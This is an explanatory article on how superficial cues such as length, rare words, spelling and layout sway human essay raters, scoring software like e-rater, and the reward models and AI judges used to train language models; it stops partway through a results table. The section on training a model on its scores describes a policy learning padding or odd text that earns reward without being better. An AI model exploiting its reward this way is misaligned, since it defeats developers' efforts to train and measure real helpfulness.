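# Superficial cues in essay scoring and in preference judgments of AI answers

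## How essays and AI answers are scored

Examiners score essays to help graduate schools choose students, and companies that build AI language models score the models' answers to help train them. In both fields, people judge texts quickly and software imitates their judgments. Superficial cues can sway both the people and the software. These cues are features visible without understanding the text, such as length, rare words or bullet points, that influence a judgment beyond what they add to quality.

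Essay scoring has the longer record. The first essay-scoring program, Project Essay Grade, appeared in 1966, so researchers have had decades to study how such scores go wrong and how test-takers respond. Large collections of judgments on AI answers are only a few years old. In outline the two systems look like this:

| | Essay test | AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text | An essay on a set topic, written against the clock | A language model's reply to a user's request |
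| Judge | A trained rater with a scoring guide | A hired person, a user or another AI system |
| Judgment | A score, often from 1 to 6 | Usually a choice between two answers |
| Software fitted to the judgments | An essay-scoring program | A reward model |
| Use of the result | A decision about the writer | Further training of the writer |

### What a score should measure

Testing specialists call the quality a score is meant to measure the construct. For an essay test, that is writing ability or some defined part of it; for an AI answer, it is usually helpfulness. Les Perelman, a writing scholar and critic of essay-scoring software, points out in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* that nobody can observe a construct directly, citing intelligence and creativity as other examples. Scorers have to infer it from a text, and other factors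 also affect the scores, such as a harsh rater, a confusing instruction or a preference for long words. Score differences caused by these factors are called construct-irrelevant variance.

Length is hard to correct for because it is partly relevant to an essay's quality. Suppose an examiner asks whether cities should close their centres to private cars. Ana writes 150 words in favour, arguing that the air would be cleaner. Ben makes the same case, then spends another 150 words on disabled residents and delivery drivers, changing the proposal to meet their needs. Chloe also adds 150 words to Ana's case, but she only repeats the point about clean air and remarks that transport matters in modern society. If a rater gives Ben and Chloe each one point more than Ana, only Ben has earned it, because he used the extra words to develop the argument. Their essays have the same word count, so a correction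 that removed every effect of length would take away Ben's point as well as Chloe's.

Researchers disagree about why longer essays usually get higher scores. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, call the link between length and score natural in timed writing, while Perelman calls it almost entirely an artifact of the short timed test.

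Researchers use a few standard statistics to describe how features such as length relate to scores. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two quantities, such as word count and score, rise and fall together. Shared variance is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.7 means that length and score have about half their variation in common. A standardized effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread. An effect of 0.5 is half a standard deviation. None of these statistics shows that two quantities measure the same thing. Reading and mathematics scores correlate highly, as ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) notes in a warning against reading too much into correlations, but they measure different constructs.

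### Prompts, rubrics and raters

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American nonprofit, runs the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. ETS's *Overview of the Analytical Writing Measure* describes the GRE's writing section as a single 30-minute task in which the test-taker reads an opinion on a general issue, called the prompt, and develops a position on it with reasons and examples. The task requires no specialist knowledge. The word processor has no spelling or grammar checker, and ETS publishes the whole pool of topics in advance.

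Raters work from a rubric, a written description of what an essay must show to earn each score. For the top score of 6, ETS's *Analyzing an Issue Task Scoring Guide* requires a clear and insightful position, full development with compelling reasons or persuasive examples, logically connected ideas, effective vocabulary, varied sentences and a superior command of standard English, though minor errors may remain. ETS lists "little or no development" among the flaws that justify a score of 1, near the bottom of the scale. The rubric sets no word count, but full development takes words and effective vocabulary may include uncommon ones. A rater who applies the rubric correctly will therefore often give a higher score to a longer essay with more learned vocabulary. It is a mistake, however, to give credit for the length or the vocabulary itself.

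Training should prevent that. In the procedure ETS recommends, experts first agree on scores for a set of sample essays, which trainees then study to learn the rubric. ETS advises choosing samples that vary in length, vocabulary and grammatical structure at each score level, which lets trainees see that essays can differ in these ways and still earn the same score. The trainees then score more essays without seeing the agreed scores, and only those who come close enough to them qualify. Once real scoring begins, raters also receive some pre-scored essays among the ordinary ones, so that supervisors can tell if a rater's standards have drifted.

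The GRE uses holistic scoring, in which a rater gives the whole essay one score. In analytic scoring, the rater gives a separate score for each criterion, such as organization, evidence and grammar. Separate scores could limit the effect of superficial cues, since a rater who admires the vocabulary can credit it under vocabulary without raising the argument's score. But the rater's overall impression may still influence the scores for separate criteria. This effect, called halo, leads a rater to give a fluent essay good marks for evidence too.

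Raters also differ in severity, a general tendency to score lower than other raters. Admissions and licensing tests usually have more than one person score each essay because of severity and other human failings, according to Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*. When two scores differ too much, the testing program sends the essay to another rater, a step known as adjudication. In a hypothetical example from ETS, a person and a computer each score an essay on a five-point scale. If their scores differ by more than one point, a second person scores the essay and the final score is the average of all three. An essay scored 3 by the first person, 4.6 by the computer and 4 by the second person would receive about 3.9. Other testing programs replace the earlier scores with a senior rater's score.

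Double scoring reveals errors only when raters disagree. ETS observes that if all raters make the same mistake, it produces no difference between any two of them. If two raters both overvalue Chloe's padding, their scores will match and nobody will call for a third rater.

### How e-rater turns an essay into a number

Human scoring is slow and expensive. More than 655,000 people took the GRE in 2012, and each wrote two essays, for a total of over 1.3 million by Zhang's count. ETS therefore also uses e-rater, a program that predicts the score a trained person would give. In 2013 ETS used e-rater only to check human scores on the GRE, but combined e-rater and human scores on TOEFL, its test of English for non-native speakers. ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) lists an e-rater score as part of the evaluation of every GRE essay.

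The program first computes a set of features, which are numbers that describe the text, and then combines them into a score. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) gives the fullest public account of the method, for a version with ten features.

Four of the ten features measure errors and weaknesses in grammar, usage, mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation) and style. A raw count would penalise long essays, which offer more chances for error, so the program divides by the number of words. It also adds one to each count, because many essays have no errors of a given type and so many zeros cause statistical problems. Each feature is therefore log((errors + 1) / words). Attali and Burstein acknowledge that this makes a longer flawless essay appear cleaner than a shorter one. Before the logarithm, a flawless essay of 200 words gets 1/200 and one of 400 words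 gets 1/400.

Two more features describe structure. Software trained on hand-annotated essays divides the text into discourse elements (introductory material, thesis, main points, supporting ideas, and conclusion). The organization feature compares these with a five-paragraph model essay that has an introduction, three main points with support for each, and a conclusion. A missing element lowers the value, but a fourth main point doesn't raise it. The development feature is the average length of the elements. Attali and Burstein write that they took great care to keep the features relatively independent of essay length, but these two together still reflect it, because the number of elements multiplied by their average length is roughly the essay's word count. These two features also generally had the most weight in the fitted scoring models.

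Word choice supplies the remaining four. One is average word length in letters. Another reflects how rare the essay's words are in English generally. The last two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of earlier essays on the same prompt, which the program sorts into groups by the score that people gave them. Within a group, each word gets a weight:

weight = (frequency of the word ÷ frequency of the group's commonest word) × log(N / n)

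Here N is the number of sample essays and n is the number that contain the word, so a word that appears in nearly every essay gets little weight. The program weights the new essay's words in the same way and measures how closely they match each group. It records which score level the essay most resembles and how closely it resembles the best essays.

Linear regression then turns the features into a score. The program puts each feature on a common scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, and adds up the results:

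predicted score = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀

The z's are the rescaled features and the w's are their weights. Regression chooses b and the weights to minimize the squared error between the predicted scores and the scores that people gave a training set of essays. These predictions cluster near the middle, so Attali and Burstein stretch them to match the spread of a single human rater's scores. Experts can also set some or all of the weights by judgment. Later versions of e-rater kept this design and added features; Cahill and colleagues list sentence variety, correct use of prepositions and common word pairings, coherence, and the use of source material.

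The program does not establish what the essay means at any point in this procedure. ETS acknowledges on its *e-rater® Scoring Engine* page that the engine cannot read. Attali and Burstein use two terms from the earlier researchers Ellis Page and Nancy Petersen. A trin is an intrinsic quality such as fluency, and a prox is the measurable approximation that stands in for it. Perelman thinks the proxes are too poor to count as measures of writing ability, because development is more than paragraph length and a rare word is often a bad choice. The defenders' best reply is that e-rater's features are few and open to inspection, so anyone can see what goes into a score and argue about it. Reward models for AI answers lack this advantage.

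### From preference labels to a reward

A request to a language model can have thousands of acceptable answers. A computer can check the results of some tasks, such as arithmetic or programming, but usually not advice, explanation or creative writing, so developers use judges for those. The basic record of a judgment is a preference label, which marks the answer a labeler judged better of two responses to the same prompt. The labeler may be a hired worker with written guidelines, a member of the public or an AI system.

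One advantage of comparing answers over scoring them is that a labeler's severity does not affect the result. A severe labeler and a lenient one might differ by two points on every answer and still choose the same winner, whereas with essay scores, statisticians have to estimate severity and subtract it. Comparison does not remove a preference for long answers, because that preference affects which answer the labeler chooses. Adjudication does not help much either, because many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so nobody learns whether a second labeler would have disagreed.

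To get from choices to scores, developers mostly use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each answer a number r, its reward, and links rewards to choices as follows:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, its chance is 88%. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding ten to every reward would leave these chances the same. A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning on its own, unlike a 3 on the GRE essay.

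A reward model is a program that computes r for any answer, including answers that no labeler has seen. It is usually a language model modified to output a single number instead of predicting the next word. In training, the developers show it the winner and loser of each labeled pair and adjust its internal parameters to reduce the penalty −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). The penalty is 0.31 when the winner's r is 1 higher than the loser's and 1.31 when it is 1 lower, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly lead to larger corrections.

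Training a reward model on labelers' choices is like fitting e-rater to human scores. The large difference is that ETS chose e-rater's features and can inspect their weights. A reward model has no such list, so any pattern in the text that helps predict the labels can influence the reward. Suppose labelers choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The formula fits those choices best when the longer answer's reward is about 0.4 higher. ETS warns that essay-scoring programs will reproduce the biases of the raters they imitate, and the warning applies equally to reward models.

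Some developers skip the fitting and use an AI judge, a language model prompted to score or compare answers. The prompt contains the user's request, the answers and some instructions, often a rubric much like an examiner's. An AI judge costs far less than a person, and developers use it to produce preference labels and to compare finished models. Unlike e-rater, it can follow an argument to some degree. But its judgments are partly shaped by earlier training on preference labels, and so by whatever cues swayed the people who gave them.

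### Training a model on its scores

The policy is the language model that the developers are training. In the standard procedure it writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The cycle repeats over a great many prompts. Developers usually subtract a penalty as the policy moves away from the model they started with, so the quantity they maximise is

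average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance measures how far the two models' probabilities for the same answers have diverged, and β sets its weight in the penalty. The penalty is needed because a reward model is most reliable on answers similar to those in its training data. With a small β, the policy can end up producing odd kinds of text that score well for no good reason, while a large β keeps it from improving much. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the policy on the labeled pairs without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but derives r(A) from how much more probable answer A is under the policy than under the starting model.

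A GRE candidate writes one essay per sitting and receives a single score, with little indication of what earned it. To learn whether padding raises the score, the candidate has to rely on coaching and rumour. An AI model trained by reinforcement learning receives a score for every answer it writes during training, and if an extra paragraph reliably adds a tenth of a point, the algorithm will tend to make extra paragraphs more common.

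## Correlations between essay length and score

Length is one of the most studied influences on essay scores, and the easiest to study, since a researcher needs only scored essays and their word counts. *Wordiness* (Powers, 2005) reviewed a selection of these studies for ETS. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reports that most of the studies in that review found correlations between 0.50 and 0.70, which means that length and score shared 25% to 49% of their variance.

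### The SAT and TOEFL figures

The SAT, an American college admission test, added a 25-minute essay in March 2005. That year, Perelman told a reporter that anyone who graded the essays by length alone would be right over 90% of the time. Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, researchers at the College Board, which runs the SAT, checked this in *Does Quantity Equal Quality?* They took 2,820 essays from the first three sittings and had temporary staff count the words. Two raters had scored each essay, for a combined score of up to 12. Word count and score correlated at 0.62, with a range of 0.57 to 0.68 across the six prompts, and word count explained 39% of the variance in scores.

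The essays averaged 290 words, with a standard deviation of about 82, and their scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. A correlation of 0.62 therefore means that an essay 82 words longer than another scored about one point higher on average (0.62 × 1.7). Predictions from word count alone would typically miss by about 1.4 points. Length is thus a strong predictor, but nowhere near right 90% of the time, a figure Perelman based on a small number of sample essays used to train raters. Kobrin and colleagues found a 220-word essay with a score of 11 and a 329-word essay with a perfect 12.

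Some students believed that reaching the second page of the answer sheet would raise their score by making the essay look long. Essays that reached it averaged 7.4 and the others 5.3. Most of this gap came from the number of words. After adjusting for word count, Kobrin and colleagues put the averages at 7.2 and 6.5, an effect of 0.40 standard deviations. The remaining gap looks like a clearer case of a superficial cue than word count does, because large handwriting and wide spacing add nothing to an argument. But the adjustment assumed that every extra word raises the score by the same amount. If the first 200 words matter more than later ones, very short essays will score lower than the adjustment predicts. Essays that stopped on the first page tended to be short, so some of the remaining gap may still come from word count.

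The number of paragraphs mattered much less. Five-paragraph essays had the highest average score, 7.7, compared with 5.6 for single-paragraph essays, but the differences nearly disappeared among essays of equal length.

For TOEFL essays, Chodorow and Burstein, in *Beyond Essay Length*, obtained a higher figure than the SAT's. They predicted the human score from word count and its square:

predicted score = a + b × words + c × words²

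If c is negative, each extra word adds less than the one before, so the formula can describe scores that rise quickly among short essays and level off among long ones. This formula explained 53% of the variance. Part of the difference from the SAT's 39% may come from the squared term, since a curve always fits at least as well as a straight line. The test-takers differed too. Fleckenstein and colleagues point out that people writing in a foreign language must spend attention on finding words, which leaves less for content and organization. A long essay may therefore be better evidence of ability on TOEFL than on the SAT.

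### Does proficiency explain the link?

If length predicts scores only because better writers write more, it should stop predicting them once a researcher controls for writing ability. Fleckenstein and colleagues tested this in the first of their two studies, with data on 2,722 eleventh-grade students in Germany and Switzerland. The students had 30 minutes to write an essay on whether a teacher's rapport with students matters more than knowledge of the subject. Two trained ETS raters scored each of the 2,389 valid essays, which averaged 311 words, on the TOEFL scale from 0 to 5.

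The researchers estimated each student's English proficiency from four measures: the student's English grade, the student's own opinion of their English writing, a reading test and a listening test. Proficiency and essay length correlated at 0.36, which is a shared variance of only 13%. They then predicted essay scores in three ways, each time including country, gender, general cognitive ability and the time of the school year as controls:

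| Predictors, besides the controls | Variance in scores explained |
|---|---|
| Proficiency | 38% |
| Length | 40% |
| Proficiency and length | 62% |

Adding essay length raised the explained variance by 24 percentage points. The increase would have been very small if length were just another sign of proficiency. Among students with equal proficiency and the same values on the controls, essays that were one standard deviation (82 words) longer scored about 0.3 points higher.

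These 24 points do not measure bias, however, because none of the four proficiency measures tested writing. Two students with the same English grade, the same confidence in their writing and the same reading and listening results can write long essays for different reasons. One thinks of an objection and works out a reply, while the other repeats herself. Skill in planning and developing an argument makes the first student's essay both longer and better, but the regression contains no measure of that skill, so it counts his whole advantage as an effect of length. Fleckenstein and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest adding tests of grammar, vocabulary and writing in the student's first language.

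The regression could also understate the bias. Teachers probably base English grades partly on written work, and two earlier experiments found that they give longer texts higher marks. If a preference for length has already raised some students' grades, controlling for grades removes part of the effect the researchers were looking for. The study establishes that general command of English explains only a small part of the link between length and score, but it doesn't show how much of the rest is due to writing skill.

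### Fluency or an artifact of the clock

Like Cahill and colleagues, Kobrin and colleagues defend the correlation. They argue that a writer needs a certain length to develop a point of view, and that the SAT's raters are supposed to reward development. On this view, a student who writes 400 relevant words in 25 minutes has shown fluency, which is part of writing ability.

Perelman replies that the test creates the correlation between length and score. He argues that nobody outside education has to write immediately on a general topic for no particular reader. A supervisor who wants a written answer within half an hour asks about a project the employee already knows. Students who have never thought about a topic have little to say in 25 minutes, so their essays differ mainly in length. He adds that readers of most real writing prefer brevity.

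His main evidence is a comparison of essays written under different time limits. Length accounted for 40–60% of the variance in scores when students had 25 minutes, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours. In an older study of untimed essays for a first-year psychology course, it accounted for 1.7%.

The time limit was not the only difference between the sets of essays behind this trend. Perelman combined College Board reports, another researcher's study and his own data from assessments at MIT, so the students, topics and graders differed as well. Word limits may also have affected the results. The psychology essays had a limit of 1,250 words, and Perelman notes that most academic assignments specify a length and that students keep to it. When essays are all about equally long, length cannot explain much of the difference between their scores, even if graders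 favor longer essays. On the SAT, for example, halving the spread of essay lengths while leaving everything else unchanged would cut the explained variance from 39% to about 14%. A word limit could therefore produce much of the decline that Perelman attributes to time.

Even if extra time does cause the decline in correlation, defenders of the SAT essay can accept it. Fluent writers get further than slow ones under a tight limit, but length is a poor sign of fluency when everyone has three days to finish. The two sides mostly disagree about whether the test should measure how quickly students write on an unfamiliar topic, and a correlation cannot settle that. The answer probably depends on the test's purpose. Speed is reasonable to measure in a foreign-language test, but Perelman has the better case when the test is used for admission to courses in which students write papers over several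 weeks.

Even if fluency is part of the construct, that would not justify giving Chloe credit for her padding. Raters may reward the development that long essays tend to contain, or they may be impressed by length itself. In one study of primary-school writing that Fleckenstein and colleagues cite, length correlated at 0.62 with scores for content and meaning but at only 0.09 with scores for grammar and spelling. If length itself had impressed those raters, a halo effect should have raised the grammar scores of longer texts too. The result fits better with raters who found more content in longer texts, although some of what they counted as content could have been padding.

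*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a study of short answers written by AI models, reports that for each of six AI judges, longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with median correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. Yet two families of models had almost the same average score: one averaged 0.875 with answers of about 230 characters, and the other averaged 0.868 with answers of about 520. The paper concludes that the judges were rewarding answers that met more of the rubric's criteria, and that such answers were usually longer. With only two families of writers, this conclusion is not secure, since the terser family may have been better and the judges' preference for length may have hidden its advantage.

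Raters' experience does not seem to weaken the link. Two studies, also cited by Fleckenstein and colleagues, found a slightly stronger correlation between length and score among experienced raters than among novices, although ETS intends its training on sample essays of varied length to make raters pay less attention to length. The experienced raters may have become better at recognizing development, or they may have picked up a habit of rewarding length. Telling which requires experiments that change an essay's length while holding its quality fixed. Kobrin and colleagues called for such experiments, and Fleckenstein and colleagues attempted one in their second study.

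### How scoring software inherits the correlation

Burstein and Chodorow explain in *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers* that they left direct measures of essay length out of e-rater because length is not a criterion in the scoring guide. E-rater's scores still correlated with length through other features. Chodorow and Burstein later found that the 1999 version explained little of the variance in human scores beyond what length alone could predict. A 2001 version predicted human scores significantly better and depended less on length, because it relied more on topical content and on the variety and complexity of vocabulary.

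In the later version of e-rater described by Attali and Burstein, length affected scores through the organization and development features. Perelman cites a 2008 study by Yigal Attali and Donald Powers of ETS in which these two features correlated so strongly with the number of words that the researchers could replace both with word count. Fleckenstein and colleagues report that in data from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, an American school survey, e-rater models with statistically fitted weights gave length more weight than human raters did. This is probably because the program cannot directly measure qualities such as insight, and length partly predicts them.

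A company that checks its software against human raters may not detect any of this. Attali and Burstein observe that a program that considered only length could agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with one another, but that "such a system is not valid". High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a program measures writing ability.

More recent programs use neural networks, which learn their own features from scored essays instead of using a designer's list. Jeon and Strube (2021), in *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, examined whether these networks also rely on length, using two collections of essays. In ASAP, a standard collection of about 13,000 essays by American school students on eight prompts, length and score correlate at 0.70 on average. In the other collection, which consists of TOEFL essays, the correlation is 0.59.

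Jeon and Strube changed one step in a simple network that reads an essay word by word and produces a list of numbers at each word. The network normally adds up these lists and divides by the essay's length, which removes most of the information about length. They instead divided by the average length of all essays on the prompt, so longer essays produced larger totals. On ASAP, they measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and larger disagreements count more. Agreement rose from 0.736 to 0.766, about the same as the 0.764 of the best earlier neural systems. On the TOEFL essays, the change brought no improvement, and the simple network still did worse than the best earlier system.

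Jeon and Strube infer that earlier systems may owe part of their success on ASAP to the strong correlation between length and score there. Their results for individual prompts weaken this inference. About 70% of the average gain came from a single prompt, where agreement rose from 0.536 to 0.706, even though length and score were less closely correlated on that prompt than on the others. The change also made almost no difference to a larger network pretrained on a great deal of general text. That network may have used better evidence than length to score the essays, or it may already have been able to detect their length.

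### Language models as essay scorers

A language model that scores essays from instructions alone has not been fitted to a particular set of human scores, so it need not reproduce their correlation with length. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared human scores with those of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, on three collections of essays:

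| Collection | What the scores cover | Length and human score | Length and model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, American school students | One holistic score | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS, learners of English | Content, organization, language | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE, learners of English | Cohesion and five aspects of language | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The correlations between length and human scores differ widely. The type of score is a more plausible explanation than the spread of essay lengths, which was wider in ELLIPSE than in ASAP 2.0. Five of the six ELLIPSE scores are for things such as grammar and vocabulary, and the primary-school study also found almost no link between length and correct language. Raters who give a single holistic score have more room to reward the development of ideas, and to be influenced by length itself.

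On ASAP 2.0, Kucia and colleagues interpret the model's lower correlation with length, 0.47, as a sign that it kept to the rubric and avoided the human habit of confusing length with quality. But random scoring errors would also lower this correlation. The model's agreement with the human scores was about 0.60 when its instructions contained the full rubric. Suppose we treat that figure as a correlation and the model's scores as human scores with random error added. Since the human scores correlate with length at 0.71, the model's scores should correlate with it at about 0.71 × 0.60, or 0.43. The observed 0.47 is slightly higher, so the ASAP 2.0 result is poor evidence that the model resists the influence of length.

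The same problem affects *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which tested four much smaller models on 1,199 essays from the original ASAP collection. The best model reached an agreement of 0.388 with the human scores. Scores based on word count alone reached 0.523, and agreement between two human raters was 0.769. In 11 of 12 set-ups, the models' scores fell relative to the human scores as essays got longer. Any scorer whose scores had little to do with the essays would show this pattern, because human scores rise with length and the scorer's would not.

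Some evidence suggests that people and models reward different things in essays. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024) compared human grades on ASAP essays with grades from ChatGPT and an early Llama model. People tended to give higher grades to longer essays with more connecting words, regardless of spelling and grammar mistakes, while both models' grades reflected the mistakes. Longer essays offer more chances for error, so a model that is strict about errors could show a weaker link between length and score without being any better at recognizing padding.

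Random error cannot explain the ELLIPSE result, because it would have made the model's scores correlate less with essay length than the human scores did, and they correlated more (0.33 versus 0.18). The model's scores for learners' language depended more on length, or on something that accompanies it, than the human scores did. This may be a halo effect, in which a well-developed essay received higher scores from the model for vocabulary and syntax as well as for cohesion.

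## Experiments on people who score essays

To test whether a feature changes scores, a researcher can prepare a counterfactual pair, which is two versions of one essay that differ only in that feature. Any difference in their average scores must then come from the feature or from chance.

*It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) reviews experiments on handwriting, spelling, grammar and print. In the earliest it describes, from 1927, a researcher named James had teachers grade four average school compositions, two in good handwriting and two in poor, then grade them again two months later with the handwriting switched. Legible copies scored nine points higher than illegible ones of similar quality.

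### Spelling and grammar errors

Many exams use essays to test knowledge of a subject such as history and are not meant to test spelling. In 1966 Scannell and Marshall asked future teachers to grade versions of a history essay that differed only in spelling, punctuation and grammar, and to grade them on content alone. According to *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!* (Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues, 2021), versions with more than three spelling errors per 100 words got lower marks for content. But in another early experiment, 480 classroom teachers graded sixteen versions of an exam answer that had between zero and 18 spelling errors and varied in neatness, and their grades did not differ significantly.

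A later, often-cited experiment is less conclusive than its reputation suggests. For *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) wrote two answers to a question about economic globalization. The first was well written but did not properly answer the question. The second answered every part of it and used sources, but contained 20 deliberate errors. Each participant graded one of the essays out of 100, once without a rubric and once with a rubric that gave only 10 points for mechanics. With the rubric, education students, most of them fairly new teachers, gave the well-written essay an average of 68.0 and the other 58.5, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. Business students gave them nearly equal averages of 58.4 and 59.2.

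Jansen and colleagues cite this as evidence that errors lower marks for content. But the essays also differed in content, so they were not a counterfactual pair. Rezaei and Lovorn considered the second answer clearly better, but the education students may have disagreed. Some participants gave the first essay points for citing sources, although it cited none. This is a smaller observation but a more informative one, because it looks like a halo effect.

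Jansen and colleagues ran a better-controlled test with four essays by secondary-school learners of English, two strong and two weak, all between 450 and 465 words long. Each essay had one version with one spelling or punctuation error per 100 words and another with seven, both rates within the normal range for such students. Fifty-one trainee teachers in Germany and Switzerland gave each essay an overall score on a six-level scale, then scored it on seven four-level scales with detailed descriptions.

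| Scale | Few errors | Many errors |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (six levels) | 3.99 | 3.32 |
| Spelling and punctuation | 3.18 | 1.78 |
| Grammar | 2.82 | 2.24 |
| Vocabulary | 2.74 | 2.31 |
| Completion of the task | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Organization of paragraphs | 2.78 | 2.46 |
| Support for arguments | 2.84 | 2.64 |
| Introduction and conclusion | 2.72 | 2.55 |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. The spelling score should drop, since that scale measures spelling, and the overall score may reasonably fall too. The other drops are halo effects. The largest were for grammar and vocabulary, at about one standard deviation. Some of this may be a matter of definition, since a reader could fairly count a missing full stop that runs two sentences together as bad grammar. The drop in the score for arguments is harder to justify, but it was smaller, at about a third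 of a standard deviation. On the same scale, strong essays scored 0.78 points higher than weak ones, a difference nearly four times as large as the effect of spelling.

A second experiment with 66 other trainees used the same essays. This time errors lowered the scores on every scale, even though 30 of the trainees had just read a warning that spelling sways teachers. The effect on support for arguments was 0.71 standard deviations.

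### Vocabulary and organization

Vögelin and colleagues applied the same design to word choice in 2019, with 37 trainee teachers in Switzerland. Each of four student essays had one version with more varied and less common words and one with plainer vocabulary. The versions with more varied vocabulary scored higher overall, as well as for grammar and the introduction and conclusion.

The richer versions also had less repetition, so this does not show that rare words impress raters. Ul-Huda (2019) raises this objection in *Does Lexical Frequency affect rater judgement of essays?* and tries to separate word rarity from variety. Ul-Huda changed how common 23.5% of the content words in a 347-word essay were, while holding the variety of words steady. Fourteen raters scored both versions, and their average scores did not differ significantly. Their comments mostly concerned other aspects of the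 essay. With so few raters, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and Ul-Huda acknowledges that the change in wording may have been too slight.

In an earlier experiment, Fritz and Ruegg made much bolder changes. They produced 27 versions of one essay, with three levels each of word errors, variety and rarity, and asked 27 raters to score the vocabulary. Only the errors had a significant effect. Scores tended to rise from low to medium rarity and then fall, but Ul-Huda points out that the versions with the rarest words were barely believable. One called the body "our mortal torso". Some raters gave a zero, perhaps because they suspected a trick.

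The experiments therefore support a rare-word effect less strongly than the correlations do. Most correlational studies that Ul-Huda reviews find that higher-scoring essays use rarer words, but proficient writers know more words and also write better in other ways.

Evidence on layout is thin. The main experiment is *Organisational quality of ESL argumentative essays* (2020), in which 53 trainee teachers scored four essays by learners of English as a second language (ESL). One version of each essay had at least five paragraphs and 12 linking expressions, such as "in addition". The other was a single block of text with three simple linking expressions. The well-organized versions scored higher on every scale. The effect size, η², is roughly the share of variance that a change accounts for once other known influences are set aside. It was 0.85 for organization, 0.35 for support of arguments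 and 0.20 for spelling, although both versions contained the same spelling mistakes. The effect on support of arguments was greater in the weak essays.

The higher spelling scores must be a halo effect. The higher scores for arguments are more ambiguous, because giving each argument its own paragraph and an introductory phrase can make reasoning easier to follow. The researchers also changed the paragraph breaks and linking words together, so their effects can't be separated. Freedman's 1979 experiment has the same limitation. Twelve teachers scored 96 rewritten essays, and content and organization affected their overall scores more than sentence structure and mechanics did. But the poorly organized versions had bad paragraphing, missing transitions and ideas in an illogical order, and the last of these is a real fault in an argument. None of these experiments varied paragraph breaks alone.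 On the SAT, the advantage of five-paragraph essays nearly vanished among essays of equal length, so the effect of paragraph breaks may be small.

### Handwriting against type

ETS researchers found that the same essays scored higher when handwritten than when typed. James's result suggests the opposite, since type is neater than any handwriting. *Effects on Essay Scores of Intermingling Handwritten and Word-Processed Essays* (Farnum, Fowles and colleagues, 1992) first reported the work, which examined the effect of mixing the two formats. According to Education Week (1994), 32 people taking a pilot test for prospective teachers each wrote one essay by hand and one on a computer. Copyists then converted each essay to the other format, keeping its mistakes.

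Russell and Tao (2004), in *Effects of Handwriting and Computer-Print on Composition Scores*, repeated the comparison with handwritten essays by 172 American school students. They typed each essay twice, once single-spaced and once in larger type with double spacing. Six raters per grade, nearly all classroom teachers, scored the essays for ideas and correct English, and no rater saw more than one version of an essay. In eighth grade, the handwritten essays averaged 16.1 out of 20 and the single-spaced copies 13.9, a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. The difference was about 0.7 in fourth grade and 0.4 in tenth.

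Part of the explanation is that mistakes are easier to see in print. Russell and Tao asked two readers to mark the errors in thirty eighth-grade essays, with the formats divided between them. They marked an average of 8.2 spelling errors per essay in print and 4.7 in handwriting. The printed copies arguably got the fairer reading on spelling, since the errors were real. But print also lowered the eighth-graders' scores for ideas, from 9.2 to 7.9 out of 12, which is consistent with a halo effect from spelling. In interviews, raters gave other reasons. They expected more polish from typed text, and some felt closer to a student whose effort they could see on the page. The sample essays that showed them what each score meant were also handwritten, which may have made the typed ones look out of place.

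The ETS researchers suspected that handwritten essays scored better than typed ones partly because they looked longer. The gap shrank when they double-spaced the typed copies to make them look longer, but they had also told the raters about the problem and instructed them to apply the same standards to both formats. Russell and Tao changed the spacing without the warning and found no significant difference between single- and double-spaced copies. The double-spaced ones scored slightly higher in fourth grade and lower in tenth. Russell and Tao's result is a reason to doubt that reaching the second page by itself helped SAT essays as much as Kobrin and colleagues' adjusted figures suggest.

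### Long and short essays with the same reference score

Fleckenstein and colleagues found in their first study that length predicted scores even among students of equal proficiency, and they designed their second to test length directly. They selected 45 unaltered essays from the first study's collection, five for each combination of three scores (2, 3 and 4) and three lengths. They measured quality by the scores of ETS's trained raters and used only essays on which both raters had agreed. Short essays had up to 261 words and long essays had at least 319.

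The raters were 84 trainee teachers in northern Germany who had never scored essays of this kind. Each received the TOEFL rubric and nine essays, one from each combination, and had 15 minutes to look through them before scoring. If length did not affect their judgment, the researchers reasoned, essays with the same reference score should get the same average whatever their length. These were the averages:

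| ETS score | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
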